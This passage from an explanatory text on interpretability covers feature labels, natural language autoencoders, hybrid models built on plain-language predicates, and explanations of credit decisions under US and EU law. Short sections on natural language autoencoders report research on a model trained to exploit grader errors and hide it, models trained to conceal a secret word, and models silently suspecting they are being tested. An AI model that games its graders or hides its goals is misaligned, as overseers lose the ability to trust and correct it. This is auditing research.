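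Next they replaced the transcoder's encoder with predictions from a larger language model, Llama 3 8B. Given a text and one feature's label, Llama rated from 0 to 10 how active that feature should be at the last token. It did this for every feature on each of 10,000 texts, making about 327 million predictions. For each text, they fed the 32 highest predictions into the transcoder's decoder, and Pythia used the result to predict the next token.

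Llama's ratings were far too high, so Paulo and Belrose corrected them with quantile normalisation, which replaces each rating with the true activation of the same rank. If a feature is active on one token in 1,000, only the highest thousandth of the ratings for that feature stay above zero.

They measured the damage by Pythia's loss, the average of

−log(probability that the model gave to the actual next token)

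The intact model had a loss of 3.19. To give a sense of scale, they compared each altered model with earlier versions of Pythia saved during its training:

| Change to the sixth layer | Loss comparable to Pythia after |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its own encoder | 25% of training |
| All features predicted from labels, with normalisation | 10–15% of training |
| Output of the feed-forward network set to zero | about the same |
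| All features predicted from labels, without normalisation | hardly any training |

Using the labels was thus about as harmful as removing the feed-forward network's contribution. A predictor that ignored every label and always answered "inactive" would have done almost as well. Replacing only some of the features didn't make the method work either. When Paulo and Belrose chose them at random, the loss rose more than if they had set the same share to zero. When they chose the features with the best labels, it rose slightly less. A sparse autoencoder at the same layer gave similar results.

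Their explanation is low specificity. For each token, 32,768 − 32 = 32,736 features are inactive, and the labels have to rule out nearly all of them:

expected false activations = (1 − specificity) × 32,736

| Specificity | False activations per token | Share of predicted activations that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |

The last column assumes that the labels also catch all 32 active features, so real figures would be lower. Paulo and Belrose found that their labels had a specificity of about 80%. A specificity of 99% would be excellent for the message classifier, giving 8 false alarms among 800 unmarked messages. In the transcoder, only about one feature in 1,000 is active at a time, so the same specificity would give roughly ten false activations for every true one.

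Normalisation removes most of the false activations, but it also sets many correctly predicted features to zero. Estimating the normalisation from too few predictions caused some of the remaining damage. When Paulo and Belrose used the real distribution of activations instead, the rewritten model did better than the model with the layer set to zero.

Llama 3 8B is also a weak reader by current standards, and a stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes. But no reader can tell apart two features whose labels mean the same thing. *DECODE* describes two features that respond to different, apparently arbitrary sets of mathematical terms. "Mathematical vocabulary" would be a fair label for either, but a reader who applied it to both would be wrong about one of them much of the time. Paulo and Belrose suggest writing labels by contrasting similar features, and the harder tests in *Massive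 Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also favor such labels.

### Describing a whole activation in text

Instead of naming thousands of features, one can have a language model describe an activation directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method for this from Anthropic in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

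- The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
- The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation.

Write h for the activation, V(h) for the text and R(V(h)) for the reconstruction. Training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where the double bars stand for the distance between the two lists of numbers. To judge the result, the team compares the loss with that of always guessing the average activation h̄:

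variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the text was no more useful than the average.

Without preparation, the verbaliser produced nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The team had Claude Opus 4.5 read many unfinished texts and write what a language model would have to be "thinking about" where each one stops. The team then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This brought the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

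The main training then used reinforcement learning. The verbaliser wrote several descriptions of the same activation and became more likely to produce those that allowed the best reconstruction, while the reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. A penalty kept the verbaliser close to its earlier writing style. After training, NLAs for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

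The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two parts could have developed a private code. Some early runs without the summaries did drift into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The team looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

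### Editing a rhyme

When Claude Opus 4.6 has to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it tends to end the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break, before the model has written the second line, already mentions a rabbit. To find out whether this reflected a plan, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

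Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They then added Δ, at various strengths, to the model's real activation at the line break. At high enough strengths, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

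The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the edit might only have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit contained no number for it to copy. But this behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

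### How often the text is false

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. For the rhyme, they quoted an introductory line that was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

To study such confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split descriptions into claims and check each against the target model's input text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were false. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

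Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that between 76% and 93% of the claims made by four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models were unsupported or contradicted by the text. When they trained their own NLAs on three open models, false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

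Their measure is strict because it compares claims only with the text so far, so a correct statement about a rhyme the model is planning could count as unsupported. But many of the errors are clearly made up. For example, one source text gives a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description has "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

These descriptions are still informative. Given only a description from one of the released NLAs, a language model could pick the text's true continuation out of ten options at least 96% of the time. The description that mentions "Kristopher Ellis" gets the name wrong, but it correctly indicates that the sentence is about to give a person's real name.

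### Identifying a state without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) attributes this combination to the training objective. The reconstructor needs information about which activation the verbaliser was given, but not about what that activation does in the model.

In their example of a model softening bad news, the description might also list apologetic words, such as "sorry", that make the state active. That list may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news, or replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would leave the reconstruction just as good. If the claim does affect the reconstruction, the description scores higher when the claim brings the reconstruction closer to the activation, whether or not the claim is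 true.

In an earlier experiment, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Both "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" identify Texas, but only the first explains how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas would rate the two descriptions equally.

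Šekrst and Geld also read the deletion results differently. False claims related to the text mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones, which suggests to them that the test favours closeness, since a test of truth would penalise both. Some further evidence supports their view. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes cases in which the reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear models fitted to the same activations still classified them better.

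Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not rely on the reconstruction score as proof, however. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and then testing these in other ways, and several hypotheses held up:

- Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the team to look for faulty training data. It found English translations of foreign-language prompts with the original foreign-language answers still attached.
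- Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the answer to a calculation when a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 by itself. A separate method, which traces how features influence the output, supported this.
- Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. Auditing agents with an NLA could find the underlying cause without access to the training data, while a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help them.

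The Russian case is the most convincing, because the faulty data existed whether or not the descriptions were accurate. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, which compared models trained to conceal a secret word with the original models. An NLA's descriptions of the differences between their activations revealed the word for most of the models.

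Šekrst and Geld accept these checks but argue that they are missing where people most need them. The Anthropic team also used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. These signs appeared more often in test conversations than in ordinary use, became rarer when the team made the tests more realistic, and rose or fell when the team altered the model's activations in the corresponding direction. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and ordinary use. But a state that represents "this prompt looks artificial" would produce the same three results, and nobody can observe the model's belief directly.

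They propose that NLAs should separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that explains its role, and mark the explanation as a hypothesis until someone tests it. The rhyme experiment suggests how to test it. An analyst edits only the explanation and runs both versions of the description through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction does not change, the score gives the explanation no support. If it does change, the analyst can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the edited explanation predicts.

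### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues tried to reduce confabulation by changing what training rewards. An ordinary NLA has to guess a single activation, and they show that this can waste information. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right with equal probability. The description "horizontal" is true and useful because it rules out two of the four directions. But the verbaliser gets no reward for it, because the average of left and right is zero and so the description does not improve the best single guess.

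In the Flow-NLA version, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation with random noise added, and uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" lets the reconstructor choose "right". The reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes noise at many levels, from slight to almost complete.

The table compares Flow-NLA with Lek and colleagues' own NLAs of the ordinary kind:

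| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA | Continuation identified, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions also had fewer writing faults, such as unfinished sentences and contradictions. They were about as useful overall, although with Apertus they were four points worse for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Language models made all these judgements. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs may have contributed to the gains.

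Even with Flow-NLA, most claims have no support in the text. Flow-NLA also does not answer Šekrst and Geld's objection, because training still rewards the verbaliser for helping to recover an activation, and a false account of what the activation does can help recover it.

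## Models that put weights on plain-language conditions

The phrase "complains about not getting a reply" describes most of the messages that the classifier marks, but it doesn't settle how much the complaint should count if the same message also brings good news. In a hybrid model, sentences supply the features, and a sparse formula or tree combines them. For the messages, an invented version might look like this:

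| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| "complains about not getting a reply" | +3 |
| "asks to cancel" | +3 |
| "reports that the problem is solved" | −4 |

A judge, usually a language model, reads each message and answers yes or no for each condition. The score is the sum of the points for the yes answers, as in any point score, and a message with 3 points or more counts as urgent. "I wrote three weeks ago and heard nothing, but the boiler works again" gets 3 − 4 = −1, so it is not urgent.

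### A formula with phrases in it

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, build several kinds of statistical model from natural-language predicates. Let φₖ(x) be 1 if the judge answers that predicate k is true of text x, and 0 if not. Their basic component gives each text in a collection a probability:

p(x) ∝ exp(w·φ(x)), where w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Kφ_K(x)

In their example, "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" has a weight of 3. If the collection contains equally many texts of each kind, the probabilities work out as follows:

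| Kind of text | w·φ(x) | exp(w·φ(x)) | Share of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, not about sport | −5 | 0.007 | 0.03% |
| English, about sport | −5 + 3 = −2 | 0.135 | 0.6% |
| Another language, not about sport | 0 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Another language, about sport | 3 | 20.1 | 94.6% |

Each weight determines how many times more or less likely a text becomes when it meets the condition. A sports text is e³ ≈ 20 times as likely as a text in the same language about something else. Being in English makes a text e⁵ ≈ 148 times less likely.

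Different restrictions on the weights give different models. For clustering, each text gets a very large weight on one predicate and zero on the rest, so the probability is spread evenly over the texts that satisfy that predicate. If "asks to cancel" is true of 50 messages out of 1,000, each of the 50 has a probability of 1/50 instead of 1/1,000. The best-fitting predicates are therefore each narrow but together cover many texts. For texts that arrive over time, the weights can change, with a penalty on sudden changes. For classification, each class has its own weights, and the model is an ordinary logistic regression on the judge's answers.

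### From a direction to a phrase

The weights are easy to fit once the phrases are known. Finding the phrases is harder, because nobody can improve a phrase by changing it a tiny amount in the best direction, as one can with a number. Zhong and colleagues get round this with a numerical stand-in. They represent each text by an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network calculates so that similar texts get similar lists. Each predicate starts as a direction of the same length, and the dot product of the two lists replaces the judge's yes or no. The procedure then has four steps:

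1. Adjust the weights and the directions in turn until the model fits the data well.
2. Sort some texts by how well they match a direction. Show the sorted list to a language model and ask what kinds of text come near the top.
3. Have the judge apply each suggested phrase to the texts. Keep the phrases whose answers correlate best with the direction, and refit the weights to the judge's answers.
4. Find the phrase that the model would miss least, fit a new direction in its place, and turn that into a phrase as before. Repeat this ten times.

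To test the procedure, they used collections whose true predicates they knew. They scored each learned phrase by

F1 = 2 × (texts where both predicates are true) / (texts where the learned one is true + texts where the true one is true)

An F1 of 1 means that the two pick out exactly the same texts. The table shows the averages:

| Method | Clustering | Texts over time | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
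| Ask a language model for phrases | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Stop after the first set of phrases | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Refine, but pick candidate phrases at random | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Full procedure | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

K-means, a standard clustering method that produces no descriptions, scored 0.65 on the same collections, so requiring descriptions barely reduced clustering quality.

The averages hide large differences between phrases. These come from a collection of encyclopedia articles:

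| True topic | Learned topic | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "athlete" | "sports" | 0.98 |
| "building" | "historical buildings" | 0.92 |
| "plant" | "a specific species of plant or animal" | 0.68 |
| "animal" | "a specific species of plant or animal" | 0.65 |
| "book" | "literary works" | 0.64 |
| "artist" | "music" | 0.37 |

The learned phrase for plants and animals is nearly perfect for the two topics together, although its score on each looks mediocre. Each topic covers 7% of the articles and the phrase covers 14%, so even a phrase that covered exactly those two topics would score only 2 × 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.14) = 0.67 on each. "Music" matches the artist topic poorly. Its score and the sizes of the two groups imply that it covers about half of the articles on artists, and that most of the articles it covers are not about artists.

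How close two phrases are in meaning is a poor guide to how much the texts they describe overlap. The articles that match "book" and "literary works" overlap much less than those that match "athlete" and "sports", even though the first pair is closer in meaning. The overlap between "athlete" and "sports" is high only because this collection has few articles that are about sport but not about an athlete, such as an article about a stadium. A newspaper archive would have many.

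Zhong and colleagues also used the classification model to compare two chatbots, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus, based on which answers people chose. Using three predicates, they found that Llama did better when a query "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question" and worse on technical questions and queries with code. The people who ran the comparison site had already reached the same conclusion by hand. But the method is slow. Clustering 1,024 queries took about 100,000 calls to the judge, which had to check every query against roughly 100 candidate phrases.

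### Using a language model only during fitting

*Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2023) presents two methods that use a language model only for fitting. The finished models check only whether certain words or phrases occur in a text, so they don't need a language model to judge it.

Aug-Linear is a weighted formula over short phrases. A plain linear model has to estimate a separate weight for each phrase, and most phrases are rare. In one set of financial news sentences, 91% of the three-word phrases appeared only once. Aug-Linear instead passes every phrase separately through BERT, an early language model, to get an embedding e, and fits a single list of numbers v for all of them:

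weight of a phrase = v · e(phrase)

After fitting, a program calculates each phrase's weight once and stores it in a dictionary. "Not bad" can have a positive weight even though "not" and "bad" both have negative ones, and a phrase absent from the training data can still get a sensible weight. Averaged over four datasets, Aug-Linear classified 87.7% of texts correctly, compared with 83.0% for a linear model on plain phrase counts and 92.9% for BERT fine-tuned on each task.

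Much of that gain depends on task-specific training, because Aug-Linear's embeddings came from BERT models already trained on the task. An earlier preprint, *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022), reports that without this training the average falls to 78.0%, below the average for plain phrase counts. Aug-Linear therefore partly reproduces, in readable form, what an opaque model had already learned about the task.

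Aug-Tree adds similar phrases to the tests in a decision tree. A greedy tree learner first picks the best phrase for a branch, such as "refund". GPT-3 then suggests 100 similar phrases, and the method keeps those that do not make the split worse. The finished test might be "contains 'refund', 'money back' or 'reimburse'". According to the preprint, this raised the AUC from 0.574 to 0.680 on tweets about emotions, and by 0.02 to 0.05 on the three other datasets. GPT-3 suggested an average of 83 distinct phrases per split, but the method kept an average of only 0.8 phrases. People rated the kept phrases as good matches for the original, with averages above 4 out of 5, but not all are synonyms. For example, the method added "consolidated" to "increased".

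### Trees that ask questions

*Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023) keeps the language model in the finished tree. Each branching point is a prompt, and the model's answer determines which branch the text follows. A tree for the messages might start with the prompt "Is the customer waiting for a reply?" and then use a different prompt for each group. The learning algorithm builds the tree greedily from the answers to many candidate prompts.

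With GPT-J, the tree classified 82.9% of texts correctly on average over 13 datasets, compared with 69.7% for a single prompt, and needed about nine calls per text. Morris and colleagues did not compare it with a tree that tests for words, but both teams used a set of film-review sentences, which allows a rough comparison. Aug-Tree classified 61.3% of these correctly, a single GPT-J prompt 77.9%, and Tree Prompting with GPT-J 90.5%, so more than half of the difference between Aug-Tree and Tree Prompting comes from running a language model on the sentence.

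Most of these results come from trees that are hard to read, because each prompt is by default a random selection of solved examples and doesn't state a condition. Morris and colleagues also built trees from questions that people had written, and from prompts that iPrompt generated for the texts at each branching point. Both kinds of prompt are readable. With the small model GPT-2, trees built from the human-written questions were also more accurate than trees built from solved examples, averaging 86.6% against 73.4% on the four datasets where the team compared them.

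A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, also has two stages. It first predicts properties that people understand, then calculates its answer from those properties alone. In later versions, a language model generates the properties. Zhong and colleagues used one such version, their classification model, to study why people remember some photographs better than others. Using six generated properties judged from the photographs' captions, they found that scenes that convey tranquillity were less memorable and scenes that show emotions were more memorable, as researchers had found earlier by hand.

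### Fit first, name afterwards

Recent systems reverse the order by fitting a small predictor to the features of a sparse autoencoder, then putting the chosen features into words. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) presents one such method, HypotheSAEs. It fits a lasso, adjusting the penalty until exactly the desired number of features, say 20, have non-zero weights. GPT-4o then writes three candidate phrases for each of these features, and a cheaper model tests the phrases on 200 texts to find the best one.

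The lasso chose the feature and not the phrase, so the phrase may predict the outcome less well. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts where a condition is true and texts where it is false, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

|S(phrase) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the smaller share of texts on which the phrase is false or the feature inactive)

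Suppose a feature is active on 100 of the 1,000 messages, and the classifier marks 60 of those and 140 of the other 900. Then S(feature) = 0.60 − 0.16 = 0.44. If the phrase has a precision and recall of 0.9, the difference can shrink by at most 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so it is at least 0.33 for the phrase. Huang and colleagues measured an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 for neuron labels. With those values the limit is 0.56, which is more than 0.44, so the phrase might predict nothing.

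HypotheSAEs produced 20 phrases each for news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. A language model then judged whether each phrase applied to each of a set of new texts, and its answers were the inputs to a regression. Of the 60 phrases, 45 had a statistically significant weight, compared with 24 for the procedure of Zhong and colleagues. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29. The older procedure took 15 hours and cost $70 on a smaller sample, because its language model has to read every training text.

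For the speeches, earlier researchers had published 300 phrases that distinguish the two parties, such as "oil companies" for Democrats. A regression on counts of these phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 conditions from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.74. The conditions are also easier to interpret. For example, the condition that matches "oil companies" is "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices", which shows the speaker's stance as well as the topic.

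On their own, even the best headline conditions, such as a reference to being surprised or shocked, were weak predictors, with AUCs of at most 0.58. All 20 together reached 0.69. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) adapts the approach for economists. It uses an autoencoder trained on an outside collection of texts, and statistical tests to identify which of the many features are related to the outcome.

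*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* applies the idea to software that decides whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Schools and journals use such detectors, and an accused writer can hardly contest a decision that comes without reasons. The researchers took autoencoders for the model Gemma 2 2B and labelled their features. They discarded every feature whose label predicted its activity poorly (a correlation below 0.7), and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to the rest. The table gives F1 scores in percent:

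| Detector | Texts like the training data | First outside test | Second outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B trained as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Sparse model on over 930 features of grammar and style | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Sparse model on labelled autoencoder features | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

The version in the last row uses a Gemma model that nobody had trained to detect AI text, though the autoencoders had extra training on such texts. It beat the plain sparse model by 13 to 20 points and did better than the opaque detector on unfamiliar texts. Another version, built from the trained detector's features, scored 75.4 on the first outside test, almost the same as the detector itself, so it seems to have inherited the detector's weakness.

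Every detector the team trained was almost perfect on peer reviews of scientific papers, so they suspected that the data was too easy. They could see why from the feature labels. One feature, for double colons after bold section headings, was active in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 AI-written ones. An auditor who reads that label can see that such a detector would fail if the AI changed its formatting, whereas the opaque detector would have given them only a near-perfect score.

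### How much of such a model can a person read?

*Explaining text data by bridging interpretable models and LLMs*, an overview of these hybrids, calls Aug-Linear "completely interpretable" and says that such models, including trees of prompts, still fully describe how they reach a prediction.

For Aug-Linear and Aug-Tree, this is true of the calculation, since whether a text contains "money back" does not depend on who reads it. But Aug-Linear is not sparse. With two-word phrases, it has 72,501 weights for one film-review dataset, one for each phrase. A person can check any single prediction by adding up a few dozen numbers, but cannot read the whole model.

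When a language model judges the conditions, the weights are just as exact, but they belong to that judge's reading of the phrase. Take a logistic regression with one condition, "complains about not getting a reply", which predicts whether the opaque classifier marks a message. The first judge below gives the answers assumed earlier for this phrase. The second accepts only explicit complaints:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
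|---|---|---|
| Marked messages where the condition is true | 140 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Other messages where the condition is true | 160 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Weight of the condition | 2.23 | 2.94 |
| Predicted chance of a mark if it is true | 47% | 71% |

Both models are correct, and they contain the same phrase. But a clerk who reads the phrase strictly and uses the lenient judge's formula would predict a 47% chance for messages that the classifier marks 71% of the time. Replacing the judge with a newer language model could cause the same kind of error even if the weights stay the same. A published model of this kind is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the judge and the prompt. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the judge. They also point out that earlier work on generated concepts, which aimed at accuracy, implicitly assumed that models and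 people interpret the concepts the same way.

A condition can also leave most of the problem unexplained. On the restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues found that a rival method predicted star ratings slightly better than theirs did. But one of the rival method's best conditions was "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which practically restates the rating. Similarly, an analyst could explain the message classifier with the single condition "is urgent" and a large weight. The formula would be as sparse as possible, but it wouldn't show how the judge decides whether a message is urgent. Measuring accuracy doesn't detect this problem, so someone has to read the conditions and check whether each is simpler than the question it helps to answer.

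The text detectors put weights on the features' activity, and the labels only describe that activity. To test the labels, the researchers had a language model rewrite texts to remove what a label described, then compared the change in the detector's output with the feature's calculated contribution. For the version in the table, the change and the contribution had the same sign for 92% of features on peer reviews and 81% on general texts, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.54. Some of the mismatch may come from the rewriting, which also changed other features. Still, for about one in five features on general texts, a writer who followed the label would have moved the score the wrong way or not at all.

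The researchers also turned some labels into exact search patterns and compared these with the features. About half matched almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. They give the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears elsewhere in the data, the label "the word Tom" will get a perfect score, even though it wrongly predicts that the feature is active on "Tom" in "Dear Tom".

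## Putting numerical explanations into words

When a lender turns someone down, the applicant rarely sees the formula behind the decision. The lender sends a letter with reasons, so it has to put the numbers into words. It can pick from a list of fixed phrases, fill in a sentence template, or have a language model write the text. Fixed phrases are the least likely to introduce errors but give the applicant the least information.

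### Ranking the reasons for a refusal

Many lenders use a scorecard, which is a point score with a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and an applicant gets 80. To find out where she lost points, the lender compares her with other applicants. The figures here are invented:

| Feature | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
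| Length of employment | 10 | 19 | 9 | 21 | 11 |
| Length of residence | 8 | 15 | 7 | 16 | 8 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 12 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 12 |
| Debts relative to income | 20 | 24 | 4 | 34 | 14 |
| Bank references | 30 | 26 | −4 | 27 | −3 |
| Total | 80 | 102 | 22 | 122 | 42 |

The lender ranks the features by shortfall and looks up a standard phrase for each of the largest shortfalls. If the letter gives two reasons, the comparison with people who just passed gives "length of employment" and "length of residence". The comparison with all applicants gives "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report". The two letters share no reasons, even though the applicant and scorecard are the same. If the letter gives four reasons, both comparisons give the same four in a different order.

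Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes both comparisons as acceptable methods and allows any other that gives substantially similar results.

The CFPB's regulation, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires a lender's reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. The lender has to name a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

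The phrases in the example come from a sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which offers 23 reasons and a line for others. Ticking the closest reason is not enough if the lender used a different factor. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references".

A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. The letter also omits what would have changed the decision. Suppose the scorecard gives at most 25 points for employment and at most 40 for debts. Even the longest employment would have raised her total only to 95, while low debts would have raised it to 100. Employment ranks first and debts fourth in the first comparison, yet only the debts could have reversed the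 refusal by themselves.

### Current US guidance

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on such letters that the agency withdrew on May 12, 2025, a 2022 circular on complex algorithms and a 2023 circular on the sample forms. The law firm Mitchell Sandler explains in its *Monthly Fintech 5 Newsletter* (2025) that the 2022 circular required even lenders that use machine learning to give specific principal reasons. The firm did not consider this idea new. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's interpretation, but lenders must still give specific reasons because the regulation requires them.

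In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists core changes on unintentional discrimination, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes, but none on the reasons for refusing credit.

Colorado will require more of banks from January 1, 2027, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes. This helps someone whose file contains an error, but a customer whose data are correct could receive a long list without learning which items mattered.

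### The EU ruling on complex formulas

European courts have faced the opposite problem of deciding how much detail is too much. The main case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

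The company told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that heard the case, the information she received showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had found her not creditworthy. An expert appointed by the court thought CK should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide scores from the six months before and after hers so she could check the information.

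The Court of Justice set a different standard, ruling that a company must explain in plain terms the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, however complex the calculation. A company does not meet this duty if it only hands over a complex mathematical formula or describes every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

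The Court added that a national court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. For the applicant in the scorecard example, the lender might write: "If your debts had been low enough to earn full points, we would have accepted you." This is more useful to her than "length of employment", and the lender can verify it by rerunning the scorecard.

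The Court held that the company had to explain how it had reached the actual result. The phrase "equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it didn't account for CK's refusal. In the terms used for surrogates and verbal descriptions, the ruling requires an explanation to be faithful as well as comprehensible. It does not settle whether a five-row scorecard would count as a complex formula, and a short scorecard might well be the clearest explanation available.

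The company had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that claims this must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in each case. It also ruled that Austria could not keep a general rule denying people access whenever a trade secret was at stake. CK may therefore have to rely on a judge to check a calculation she is not allowed to see.

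### SHAP: points for a model that has none

The scorecard gives points for each feature, so finding the shortfalls takes only subtraction. An opaque model has no such points, so analysts often use SHAP to calculate a substitute called a feature attribution, which lists each feature's numerical contribution to one output. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, building on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 formula for dividing a group's gains among its members.

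Write f(S) for the model's average output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and the other features vary as they do in a reference group. With m features in total, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ f(S with i added) − f(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and 3!, for example, means 3 × 2 × 1. The formula has a simple interpretation. Imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time in random order. The SHAP value of a feature is the average change in the output when it is revealed. The values always add up:

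model's output = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

where φ₀ is the average output for the reference group.

Suppose a model uses two features to predict the risk that an applicant will not repay:

| Features revealed | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| High debts | 16% |
| Short employment | 12% |
| Both | 30% |

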